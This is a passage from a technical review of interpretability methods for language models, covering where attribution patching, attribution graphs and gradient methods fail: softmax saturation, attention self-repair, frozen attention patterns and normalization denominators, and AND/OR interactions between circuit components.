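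The correction is exact only for the softmax of the patched head. The rest of the model, including the softmax in every later head, is still linearized. Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error in attribution patching to this downstream linearization.

On IOI, AtP\* did notably worse when Kramár and colleagues patched clean values into the corrupted run than when they did the reverse, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Saturation in later heads could be the reason, but saturation in the patched head's own softmax can't be, since AtP\* computes that step exactly.

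### When several positions carry the same information

The gradient with respect to an attention score can also vanish when no single weight is close to 0 or 1. Raising the score $s_j$ slightly increases the weight $A_j$ at the rate $A_j(1-A_j)$ and reduces each other weight $A_k$ at the rate $A_j A_k$. To get the effect on the metric, we multiply each rate by the derivative for that weight and add everything up:

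$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = A_j(1-A_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k \ne j} A_j A_k\, g_k$$

The weights sum to 1, so $1-A_j$ is the sum of all the other weights. Substituting this gives

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k} A_k\,(g_j - g_k) = A_j\,(g_j - \bar{g})$$

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) derives the same expression in terms of value vectors. The gradient is the attention weight times the difference between the value at position $j$ and the attention-weighted average value, measured along the direction that affects the target.

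Saturation is one case in which this product is small. If $A_j$ is close to 0, the first factor is small. If $A_j$ is close to 1, position $j$ dominates the average, so $g_j - \bar{g}$ is small. That difference is also small when the head spreads its attention over several positions that all affect the metric in the same way. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) calls this attention self-repair, because the softmax makes up for the loss of one position by moving its weight to the others.

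Their example has three positions with attention weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values 1, 1 and 0. We can think of a head that copies a name from two places where it appears in the text. The output is 1. If we remove the attention score for one mention, all of its weight moves to the other mention and the output is still 1. Only removing both scores shifts attention to the third position and brings the output down to 0. The gradient for either of the first two scores is

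$$0.5 \times \big(0.5 \times (1-1) + 0 \times (1-0)\big) = 0$$

Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad with two soldiers. Stopping only one from shooting doesn't save the prisoner, so someone who tested the soldiers one at a time would conclude that neither was responsible for the death.

The derivatives with respect to the attention weights are nonzero in this example. Nanda's attention attribution, which multiplies each weight by its derivative, would give both mentions a score of 0.5. The gradient vanishes only when the backward pass continues through the softmax to the scores, and from there to the queries and keys.

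A real softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so the gradient is small but not zero. Edin and colleagues prove a bound for the case where $g$ is the same at every position with a weight above some small threshold $\epsilon$. For each of these positions, the size of the gradient is at most

$$\epsilon\, A_j \sum_{k:\,A_k \le \epsilon} |g_j - g_k|$$

This can happen even when the value vectors differ, as long as they differ only in directions that don't affect the metric. Two tokens with quite different meanings can therefore be interchangeable on a particular task.

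To see how common this is, Edin and colleagues searched for cases in language models with a procedure that looks at one head's attention weights from one position at a time:

1. Rank all attention weights in the model by $g_j A_j$, and keep the sets that include at least one weight in the top 1%.
2. Of these, keep the sets with at least two weights above 0.01.
3. Count a set as self-repair if the standard deviation of $g$ across those positions is less than a tenth of its mean.

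They found cases in every input, averaging from 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Input length probably explains part of this range, since average length runs from 78 tokens in the tweet dataset to 1,184 in the question-answering passages.

These counts are hard to interpret without a total. Llama-3.2 1B, one of the models they tested, has 512 heads, so an input of 336 tokens (the average for one of their fact-checking datasets) has about 170,000 sets of attention weights. Even 1,200 cases would be less than 1% of these sets, although the search selects sets that matter for the output. The counts also depend on thresholds that the researchers chose for plotting. When they varied the last threshold between 0.05 and 0.2, higher values added more cases with weaker self-repair.

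Their more convincing evidence comes from an intervention. In the cases they had identified, they removed the two largest attention scores, first separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, as the derivation predicts. They report similar results for three scores.

### Which errors an exact rerun reveals

These two causes are easy to confuse. For example, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes Edin and colleagues as claiming that the softmax gradient "is easily saturated". But an exact rerun affects the two problems differently. To compare them, suppose the three positions in the self-repair example have scores of 0, 0 and −10, which gives weights of almost exactly 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

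| Patch | Exact effect | Attribution patching | Recomputed softmax | Frozen pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated head: one key, advantage 6 to −2 | −0.88 | −0.02 | −0.88 | 0 |
| Shared information: one key, score lowered by 20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Shared information: both keys, each score lowered by 20 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Shared information: query, scores become −10, −10 and 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0 |

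For the patch to both keys, the estimates in the table are the sums of the two separate scores.

In the saturated head, activation patching of the single key shows the full effect, and so does recomputing the softmax. But when two positions share information, patching one key has almost no effect, even in an exact rerun. Recomputing the softmax doesn't help either, because the formula for keys still contains the factor $g_t - \bar{g}$, which is nearly zero. Attribution patching is accurate here by the usual standard, since it agrees with activation patching, so a validation study that uses single-component patching as its reference cannot detect the problem, however many components it checks.

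Unlike patching a single key, patching a query changes all of the head's scores at once. If the new query moves attention away from both mentions of the name, activation patching shows the full effect, but the gradient still misses it. Information shared between the mentions therefore hides the effects of individual keys, and of the components that feed into them, more than the effects of queries.

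A score of zero for one key is correct if we want to know what would happen if only that key changed. It is misleading if we want to know whether the model uses the information at that position, or what would happen if an earlier component changed both keys. Edin and colleagues try to estimate the joint effect with GIM, a modified backward pass that uses a flatter softmax. They acknowledge that this assumes every perturbation changes all the interacting scores together, which may be false for some inputs and models.

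## Attention patterns held constant in attribution graphs

An attribution graph avoids vanishing softmax gradients because it reuses the original attention weights instead of differentiating the softmax. To see what this leaves out, write $v_j = W_{OV}x_j$ for what a head would copy from position $j$. If a patch changes both the values and the attention weights, the head's output changes by

$$\Delta h_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\Delta v_j + \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\,v_j + \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\,\Delta v_j$$

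With a frozen attention pattern, only the first sum remains. The graph includes changes in the content that a head copies, weighted by how strongly the head attended to each position. It omits all effects of changes in where the head attends.

Suppose a sentence mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". An attention head at the second "Aunt" puts a weight of 0.9 on "Sally" because "Sally" followed the first "Aunt", and each unit of attention adds 5 to the logit for "Sally". If we replace the first "Aunt" with "Uncle" and the weight drops to 0.1, the logit falls by 4. With the attention pattern frozen, the weight stays at 0.9 and the predicted fall is 0, because the head would still copy the same information from "Sally".

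### Two failures on Claude 3.5 Haiku

Ameisen and colleagues ran into this problem with a very similar prompt, "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Even two-layer models can do this with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy it. The attribution graph has direct edges from "Sally" features on the name to "say Sally" features and to the output logit. It doesn't show why the model attends to that name, and the first "Aunt" is not part of the explanation. Earlier methods could explain induction in small models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graph might count as a regression.

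The other prompt is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers "B", and the graph traces this answer to the token "B" and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model picked 1945, so much the same graph could belong to any question whose answer is B. Ameisen and colleagues manually found three features that are active on the correct option, and interventions showed that these features affect the answer. They guessed that the model's last position attends to the option with these features, but could not confirm this from the graph.

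They report many more prompts where attention is central and the graph is "essentially useless", and say they chose their case studies to avoid this. Their published examples are therefore a poor guide to how often the method works. Holding attention patterns constant may also affect graphs that look successful. In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the word acts mainly through attention patterns.

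They defend freezing the attention patterns on the grounds that it splits the problem into two well-defined halves. One half is what the model computes given those patterns, and the other, which they leave for separate study, is why the patterns form. This split works for describing a single run, but less well for predicting the effects of a change. The third sum in the formula above belongs to neither half, because it is nonzero only when a change affects both the value at a position and the attention to it.

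### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and several of the same researchers returned to both prompts in July 2025.

 

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score before the softmax. This score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in the residual stream at the query position if the key position stays fixed, and vice versa. If we write each residual stream as a sum of features, the score therefore splits into one term for each pair of features:

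$$\sqrt{d_k}\; s = \sum_{m,n} a_m\, c_n\; f_m^\top W_{QK}\, g_n + \text{terms with biases and reconstruction errors}$$

Here $a_m$ and $f_m$ are the activation and vector of a feature at the query position, $c_n$ and $g_n$ are those of a feature at the key position, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. If the two activations are 3 and 2 and the product of the vectors through $W_{QK}$ is 0.5, the pair contributes 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3. A negative term lowers attention to the key position.

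A list of pairs is useful only if we know which heads matter for the graph. An edge between transcoder features several layers apart can run through many chains of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option to skip attention, there are already 13³ = 2,197 routes through three layers, even if we ignore the choice of positions. Kamath and colleagues avoid this as follows:

1. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct an activation from a small number of active features, on the residual stream at every layer.
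2. They draw edges only between features in adjacent layers, so that each edge passes through at most one head at a time.
3. They split the attention part of each edge into one contribution per head, which they call head loadings.
4. For the heads with the largest loadings, they list the feature pairs behind the attention score, largest first.

The second step routes edges through the MLPs themselves instead of bypassing them with transcoder features, so Kamath and colleagues have to linearize the MLPs at the current input. The new graphs explain more about attention, but they have a linearization error found in gradient attribution that the original graphs were designed to avoid.

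### What the feature pairs revealed

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads supply the information needed for the second search by moving "Aunt" to the "Sally" position. To test this, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of selected heads but left the values unchanged. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

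They had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough. They attribute this to later heads, which normally compensate by attending to the name themselves but can't do so when their patterns are frozen.

On the multiple-choice question, "correct answer" features on the key side attract attention, especially when query-side features indicate that the model is about to answer such a question. Shifting the "correct answer" features to another option changed the model's answer. This confirms much of the original guess, but it doesn't explain how the model recognizes 1945 as correct, because error nodes hide the inputs to the "correct answer" features.

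In one example, Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they clash. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The comparison takes place in the attention scores, which the original graphs leave out. The researchers had expected the model to work out the banana's colour and compare it with the stated one, but they found no clear evidence of this.

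Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe another such case, a head that matches rhymes. At "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream" because the words share a vowel sound, then copies the line break as an ordinary induction head would. It differs from an ordinary induction head only in its queries and keys. They also re-examined the head that selects multiple-choice answers and found that it seems to retrieve content more generally when the model has marked that content as relevant.

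### The number of pairs

Ameisen and colleagues had anticipated this approach and warned of a "quadratic explosion". They count around a hundred active features per token position, so each attention score involves about 10,000 feature pairs. In a model with 144 heads, such as GPT-2 small, a 100-token prompt has about 727,000 scores and therefore more than 7 billion pairs. Head loadings reduce the number of scores that need inspection, but Kamath and colleagues still call their method "somewhat brute force".

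*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) warns against considering only the features that the graph already shows a head copying, because the features that matter for what a head copies need not be the ones that determine where it attends.

Another option is to change the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 with a penalty on attention connections until only 0.22% of them remained active, with almost no loss in prediction quality. Finding the heads and pairs of positions behind the edges of one graph then took minutes instead of hours. To account for 90% of an edge's attribution, they needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the connection from "large" to "small",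 compared with more than forty in the ordinary model.

Draye and colleagues consider this circuit consistent with what Kamath and colleagues found for a French version of the prompt. But "opposite" features mainly affect the keys in the retrained GPT-2, whereas the ones Kamath and colleagues suppressed in Haiku were in the queries. Also, a circuit in a retrained model isn't necessarily the one the original model used.

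### What remains unexplained after the softmax

The contributions of feature pairs add up to the attention score, but the head uses the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all the other positions. A score of 3 gives a weight of 0.95 if the only other position has a score of 0, and a weight of 0.05 if the other score is 6. Explaining why a head attends to one position may therefore require knowing why it doesn't attend to another. Kamath and colleagues can list the pairs for every position, including negative ones, but they have to look for important competing positions by hand. Luger and colleagues still had this problem in May 2026. Their example is a head that attends to A if A is present and otherwise to B, a pattern nobody could discover by examining one pair of positions at a time.

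Saturation also makes the size of a pair's contribution misleading. If two pairs contribute 5 and 3 to a score and the only competing score is 0, removing the larger one only lowers the attention weight from 0.9997 to 0.95, while removing both lowers it to 0.5.

The split is also exact only if the normalization factor is held fixed. Kamath and colleagues first linearize any normalization layer that comes before the queries and keys. In models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, the score also contains positional information that isn't in the residual stream. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position in the "Aunt Sally" prompt for later work.

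Even a sensible list of feature pairs may not predict what a head does on other inputs. Luger and colleagues studied a head that connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs suggested that it would do so for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they put each of these years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

### Tracing the causes of attention without a replacement model

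ACC++, a method from 2026, includes the softmax in its calculation. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, apply it to the original model, with no transcoders, autoencoders or contrast prompts. For a head that attends from one position to another, it works as follows:

1. Write the residual stream at one of the two positions as the sum of the outputs of earlier heads, MLPs and the embedding.
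2. Break the head's query–key matrix into separate channels with a singular value decomposition. Each channel pairs one direction on the query side with one on the key side.
3. Project each earlier output onto each channel. Every combination of an output and a channel is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their effect on the actual attention weight, using integrated gradients.
5. Remove candidates from the top of the ranking and recompute the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

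The removed signals become edges in the circuit. The procedure then repeats for the earlier heads that produced them, using only the activations from one forward pass. Because the fifth step uses the real softmax over all positions, it accounts for competition between positions. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) used an older method of this type, which followed only positive contributions to the score and only heads with at least half their attention on one token.

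For indirect object identification (IOI) in Gemma-2 2B, ACC++ circuits have 215 edges on average, compared with 7,086 for the previous version. That version used a linear stand-in for attention, but it also defined signals less precisely, so we can't tell how much of the reduction comes from using the exact softmax.

The circuits also show that GPT-2 small solves IOI differently depending on the order of the names. If the correct name comes second, four heads mark it as the second item in a pair, and head 9 of layer 9 attends to it because of that mark. If it comes first, the same head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In both cases the head copies a name, and a frozen attention pattern would retain only the copying.

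ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to send a signal. That is what attribution graphs do best, so the two methods complement each other. ACC++'s signals are harder to interpret than the edges of a good attribution graph. An automated test found a description that fit better than chance for 63% of signals in GPT-2 small, but for only 31% in Gemma-2 2B. Franco and colleagues also have no principled way to choose the threshold in the fifth step.

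### How much of an effect passes through attention weights

These examples show that freezing attention can hide the main step of a computation, but they don't show how often this happens. The broadest measurement comes from Tanyel and Ayvaz (November 2026). They patched the whole residual stream at one position and layer, using the logit difference as the metric, then repeated the patch with all later attention patterns fixed at their values from the unpatched run. MLPs and normalization still responded as usual, so the difference between the two results isolates the effect of freezing attention.

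The experiment covered 18,221 combinations of task, model, layer and position, drawn from six models with 124 million to 1 billion parameters and 78 tasks, including subject–verb agreement, movie sentiment, factual completion and IOI. With attention frozen, the patches kept 0.90 of their summed effect.

This supports attribution graphs, but less strongly than it appears to. The figure is a ratio of two sums, so it gives little information about individual prompts. The ratio would also be 0.90 if nine prompts kept their whole effect and a tenth prompt with an equally large effect lost all of it. Patches near the end of the model raise the ratio almost automatically, because few later attention layers remain whose patterns could change.

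The choice of prompts probably matters too. Many of the sentence pairs differ in only a word or two, such as "sweet" and "vile" in a movie review. A frozen attention pattern handles these pairs well when a head can attend to the same position in both sentences and only the content there differs. In the "Aunt Sally" and multiple-choice prompts, by contrast, the difficult part is attending to the right position.

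Some direct evidence suggests that freezing attention removes more of the effect in some tasks than in others. Tanyel and Ayvaz also trained single directions in the residual stream to change the output as much as possible when patched. In two groups of tasks, freezing attention removed a median of 57% to 72% of the effect, depending on the model. One group tests words like "any" that need a negative such as "no" earlier in the sentence, and the other tests questions and relative clauses with a gap to fill. For subject–verb agreement, freezing attention removed only 16% to 26%. These percentages don't apply to ordinary patches, which rely on attention much less than the trained directions do, but they make it unlikely that one average fits every task.

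*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examines vectors that researchers add to a model's activations to change whether it refuses a request. Keeping the attention weights as they were without a vector reduced the vector's performance by a similarly small amount, 8.83% on average, whereas blocking the vector's effect on the values that heads copy changed the success rate by at least 45.17%. The 8.83% figure is again an average, and it covers only one behaviour.

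Researchers can directly measure the error from freezing attention on a particular prompt by patching a component twice, once with attention free to change and once with it frozen, and comparing the results. Validation experiments that freeze attention throughout, as *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) does to isolate the MLP pathway, can't measure this error.

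## Normalization layers: fixed or linearized scale factors

Attribution graphs freeze normalization denominators as well as attention patterns, whereas gradient attribution and attribution patching linearize both. For a residual stream vector $x$ with $d$ entries, RMSNorm computes

$$y = \frac{x}{r}, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}$$

if we leave out the learned scale factors and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, but that step is linear, so in both versions all the error comes from the division.

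### Two estimates of the same change

Suppose a patch changes $x$ by $\delta$. With a frozen denominator, the output changes by $\delta/r$. The full derivative also takes the change in $r$ into account:

$$\Delta y \approx \frac{1}{r}\,(\delta - p\,x), \qquad p = \frac{x \cdot \delta}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

Here $p$ is the component of $\delta$ along $x$, as a fraction of the length of $x$. If $\delta$ is parallel to $x$, then $\delta = p\,x$ and the estimated change is zero. If $\delta$ is perpendicular to $x$, then $p$ is zero and the full derivative gives the same estimate as the frozen denominator.

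An estimate of zero is correct for a patch that only makes $x$ longer or shorter. But when one component supplies most of $x$, its output points mostly along $x$. The gradient then assigns no effect to most of that output, even though removing the component could leave a vector that points in a completely different direction.

For example, if a residual stream has two entries, (3, 4), and one component wrote the 4, the denominator is 3.54 and the normalized output is (0.85, 1.13). Removing the 4 lowers the denominator to 2.12. The table shows what each method predicts for this patch and for the reverse one, which starts from (3, 0) and adds the 4.

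| Normalized output | Remove the 4 from (3, 4) | Add the 4 to (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the patch | (0.85, 1.13) | (1.41, 0) |
| True output after the patch | (1.41, 0) | (0.85, 1.13) |
| Prediction with frozen denominator | (0.85, 0) | (1.41, 1.89) |
| Prediction with linearized denominator | (1.39, 0.72) | (1.41, 1.89) |

When we remove the 4, the two methods get different entries wrong. Freezing the scale factor correctly predicts that the second entry becomes zero, but misses the rise in the first entry, which is now divided by a smaller number. The full gradient predicts that rise almost exactly, but leaves 64% of the second entry in place.

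The gradient's accuracy on the first entry is partly luck. If we remove the 1 from (3, 1) instead, the first entry of the output rises by 0.07, while the gradient predicts 0.13 and freezing predicts 0. The errors also depend on the metric. If the metric is the first entry of the output minus the second, removing the 4 from (3, 4) raises it by 1.70, but freezing predicts 1.13 and the gradient predicts 0.95, so both are at least a third too low.

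In the reverse patch, the two methods make the same wrong prediction. The added component of 4 is at a right angle to (3, 0), so the derivative of the denominator is zero at the starting point, and linearizing the denominator is the same as freezing it. Neither method accounts for the new component shrinking the old one. Whether the two methods share an error can therefore depend on which of the two prompts we start from.

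The missing derivative along $x$ also makes gradient attribution scores add up to almost zero at a normalization layer. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) proved that when gradient times input passes backward through LayerNorm, the total of the scores shrinks to a fraction $\epsilon/(\epsilon + \sigma^2)$ of its value, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the input's entries. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and a variance of 1, that is one part in 100,000. Individual scores can still be large, because positive and negative scores cancel. If the metric is the first entry of the output for (3, 4), the 3 gets a score of 0.54 and the 4 gets −0.54. With a frozen denominator, the remedy Ali and colleagues propose, the scores are 0.85 and 0.

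### When the change is small

These two-entry vectors exaggerate the problem. Nanda points out that in a high-dimensional space, two vectors are almost at right angles unless they are strongly correlated, and most of the residual stream is unrelated to the circuit under study. If a component is at a right angle to the rest of the stream and a tenth as long, adding it raises the denominator by only 0.5%. Both methods ignore this increase, but the resulting error is negligible.

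*Observable Propagation* (2023) uses the same geometry to speed up its calculations. It treats the gradient of LayerNorm as division by the length of the input $x$, because removing a typical vector's component along $x$ barely changes that vector.

A patch to the whole residual stream at one position can be as large as the stream itself, which is why Nanda blamed the final normalization for his poor estimates of such patches. Patching a single head can also make the estimates poor, because several components of a trained model often push toward the same answer and their outputs therefore point partly in the same direction.

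### How removing one component rescales the others

At the final normalization, we can write down how the change of scale from removing a component affects the metric. Let $M$ be the metric before the patch, $F$ the change predicted with a frozen denominator, and $\rho$ the old denominator divided by the new one. If the metric is a linear function of the normalized vector, without a constant term, then the change is

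$$\begin{aligned}
\text{exact:} \quad & \rho F + (\rho - 1)M \\
\text{frozen:} \quad & F \\
\text{linearized:} \quad & F - pM
\end{aligned}$$

Rushing and Nanda (2024) derived the exact version in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, using the logit of the correct next token as the metric. Researchers had often treated LayerNorm as a technicality to approximate as linear or ignore. That can fail for a single head because the formula's $(\rho - 1)M$ term depends on the whole logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution to it.

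Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12, a head contributes 0.5 of this, and removing the head shortens the residual stream by 5%. If the denominator is frozen, the predicted logit falls by 0.5. The actual logit rises by 0.1, because dividing by the smaller denominator increases the remaining 11.5 to 12.1. The full gradient would also predict a small rise if the head's output lies mostly along the residual stream.

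To see how often this happens, Rushing and Nanda ran Pythia-160M on a million tokens of its training data and removed head 2 of layer 11. This is the model's last layer, where attention and the MLP run in parallel, so only the final LayerNorm can respond to the change. They looked at the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct logit. LayerNorm scaled up the other components on 91% of these tokens when the head's output was replaced with one from unrelated text, on 99% when it was replaced with its average, and on all of them when it was set to zero.

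Even a small change of scale can matter. If $\rho$ is 1.02 and two tokens' logits differ by 10, rescaling increases the difference by 0.2, while a head's whole direct contribution is often only about 1.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across several models, this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a removed head's direct effect. They consider the figure rough because it varies widely between tokens and they had to clip each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

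They also suspect that the rescaling is a side effect of the intervention, because the model was never trained with a head missing, so they suggest avoiding zero as a replacement value or freezing LayerNorm during the ablation itself. The second option changes the reference as well as the estimate. A method with frozen denominators would then make no error at this step, and the full gradient would be wrong. Which method errs therefore depends partly on whether we count rescaling as part of a component's effect.

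### A possible cause of wrong effect sizes in attribution graphs

When Ameisen and colleagues perturb their local replacement model and the original model in the same way, the effects in later layers point in significantly correlated directions but differ greatly in size. They suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause this difference in size. Changes in attention patterns can't explain it, because they froze those patterns in both models for this comparison.

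In the original model, a perturbation that lengthens the residual stream also increases the normalization denominators in later layers, which partly offsets the perturbation. The local replacement model keeps these denominators fixed, so an overshoot can grow from layer to layer. An overshoot of 10% per layer would compound to a factor of 2.6 after ten layers.

But the errors in magnitude were worse for larger transcoders, even though they all use the same frozen denominators. Something else probably contributes, such as features that respond to the perturbation differently from the original MLPs. Freezing the denominators in the original model too, as was done with attention, would show how much of the gap is due to normalization.

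### GPT-2 without normalization

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested the role of normalization by replacing the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average over a batch of text. Replacing them all at once broke the model, so they changed one LayerNorm at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement. GPT-2 small needed 300 training steps and GPT-2 XL needed 800.

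Baroni and colleagues trained copies of GPT-2 to work without LayerNorm and, as a control, trained other copies for the same number of steps with LayerNorm in place. On one set of test texts, the loss of the models without LayerNorm was only 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with it.

They first tested direct logit attribution, which calculates a head's direct contribution to a logit with the final normalization's denominator frozen. This contribution is $F$ in the formula above, apart from the sign. They compared it with the exact change from subtracting the head's output just before the final normalization. The average error was 49% of the average effect in the original GPT-2 small, 58% in the control and 0% in the model without LayerNorm.

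The 0% was guaranteed, because the two calculations are identical when the denominator is constant. The 49% shows how much error a single frozen denominator can cause, but it probably overstates the error in a typical patching experiment. Subtracting a head's whole output usually changes the length of the residual stream more than swapping in a value from a similar prompt does. The metric was also the logit of one token. In a logit difference, any error shared by both tokens would cancel out.

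In the second test, Baroni and colleagues checked whether attribution patching becomes more accurate without LayerNorm. They used 480 indirect object identification (IOI) prompts and patched the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 small, where attribution patching is especially inaccurate. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions and compared the totals for the model without LayerNorm and the control.

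Attribution patching did not improve. Measured by normalized logit difference, it got worse by an average of 0.026 per layer, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers, so some layers got slightly better and others slightly worse. Baroni and colleagues had expected an improvement and conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinear steps. This is strong evidence against Nanda's explanation, at least for the task and model he used. It also fits Zhang and Wang's view that LayerNorm is mostly linear in normal operation.

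The formulas above may explain why the final normalization causes less error than he thought. Suppose the logit difference is −3 on the corrupted prompt and +3 on the clean one, and we patch the entire final residual stream at the last position. If the two vectors have the same length, the frozen estimate equals the true change of 6. The linearized estimate depends on the angle between the vectors, and is 5.7 if their cosine similarity is 0.9 and 4.5 if it is 0.5. The final normalization therefore causes a large error only if the two prompts produce very different vectors, which is probably not the case for prompts that differ only in their names.

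The experiment doesn't rule out normalization as a source of error in an ordinary model, because the training also changed the rest of the network. In GPT-2 medium, the residual stream at the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without LayerNorm it stays between roughly 300 and 500. Baroni and colleagues suggest that attention and MLP layers must then handle more variation in their inputs, so removing one source of error may have made others worse. A cleaner test would keep the original model and freeze its normalization denominators in both the activation patching runs and the gradient. The result also covers only one task and a model from 2019.

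Nanda argues that freezing the denominators is principled if the model doesn't use normalization to compute anything. But GPT-2 medium does use normalization for computation, at least through a few neurons in its last MLP layer. These confidence neurons have large output weights but affect all logits about equally, so they barely change which token the model prefers. By increasing the norm of the residual stream, they can make LayerNorm shrink the differences between logits, which makes the model less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, the loss of the original model increased, but the change had no effect on the version without LayerNorm.

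If the metric is a logit difference, a method with frozen denominators scores a confidence neuron at about zero, because the neuron changes both logits equally. The full gradient can detect the neuron if it is already active on the prompt where we take the derivative, because its output is then part of $x$. If the neuron is inactive there and the patch turns it on, its output is probably nearly orthogonal to $x$, and neither method detects it.

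## Thresholds and interactions between components

Softmax and normalization are smooth functions, but many units inside a model switch on at a threshold. Take a unit with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and the output

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The unit is active only when both inputs are 1, and its output is then 0.5. At (1, 1) the gradient for each input is 1, so the tangent predicts that removing one input will lower the output by 1. The output can't go below zero, so it falls by only 0.5. At (0, 0) the gradient is 0, and switching on one input indeed changes nothing, but switching on both raises the output to 0.5.

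A unit that computes $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ outputs 1 when either input alone is 1. At (1, 1), the gradient is 0. Removing one input leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0.

| Unit and starting point | One input: gradient estimate | One input: true change | Both inputs: sum of gradient estimates | Both inputs: true change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed, from (1, 1) | −1 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
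| Both needed, from (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Either enough, from (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Either enough, from (0, 0) | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |

Only the top row contains an error by the usual standard, because only there does the gradient disagree with activation patching of a single input. In the other rows the two agree, and both miss the interaction, the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. For a function $f$ of two such inputs, the interaction is

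$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The interaction is 0.5 for the unit that needs both inputs and −1 for the unit that needs either. It is the same from both starting points, but the starting point determines whether the separate effects are zero, making the inputs look irrelevant. A second-order correction doesn't help with the ReLU, because its second derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold.

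### Patching in both directions

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call these units AND and OR gates, and call a unit an ADDER gate if the effects of its inputs add up. Noising starts from the clean prompt, which corresponds to (1, 1), so it reveals the inputs of AND gates but not those of OR gates. Denoising starts from (0, 0) and does the opposite. Both methods reveal the inputs of ADDER gates.

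A search that removes edges one at a time, such as ACDC, can still find part of an OR gate when noising. Once it has removed one input, the other becomes necessary, so the search keeps whichever input it tests last. Gradient scores are all computed on the unpatched run, so they don't measure one input's effect after the other has been removed. According to Chen and colleagues' analysis, gradient scores miss every edge of an OR gate when noising and every edge of an AND gate when denoising.

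The analysis also assumes that gradients find all AND edges when noising. That assumption holds for the ReLU unit but not in general, because a saturated attention head can have a gradient near zero even when patching a single key has a large effect.

Chen and colleagues propose scoring every edge twice, once with noising and once with denoising. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, edges found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and edges found by both belong to ADDER gates. For gradient methods, this takes just one more backward pass. The classification depends on how many edges are kept from each method, since keeping more from one would make some ADDER edges look like AND or OR edges. They therefore keep the same number from both.

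Chen and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small with indirect object identification (IOI), Greater-Than and a noun-pronoun agreement task. Removing a circuit found by both noising and denoising damaged performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found by noising alone. The gap was largest for gradient scores, as we would expect if those scores had missed the OR edges entirely. But when the circuits ran on their own, the ones found by both methods reproduced the model's behaviour no better than the others. Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage over existing methods.

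They also removed one or two edges into the same component on IOI. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but this was almost guaranteed, since they had labelled edges as OR partly because noising didn't find them. The result for AND edges is more informative. Removing two changed the output about as much as removing one, as in the top row of the table. The OR gates in their IOI circuit almost always joined heads with the same function, which suggests that many of these heads back each other up. The AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

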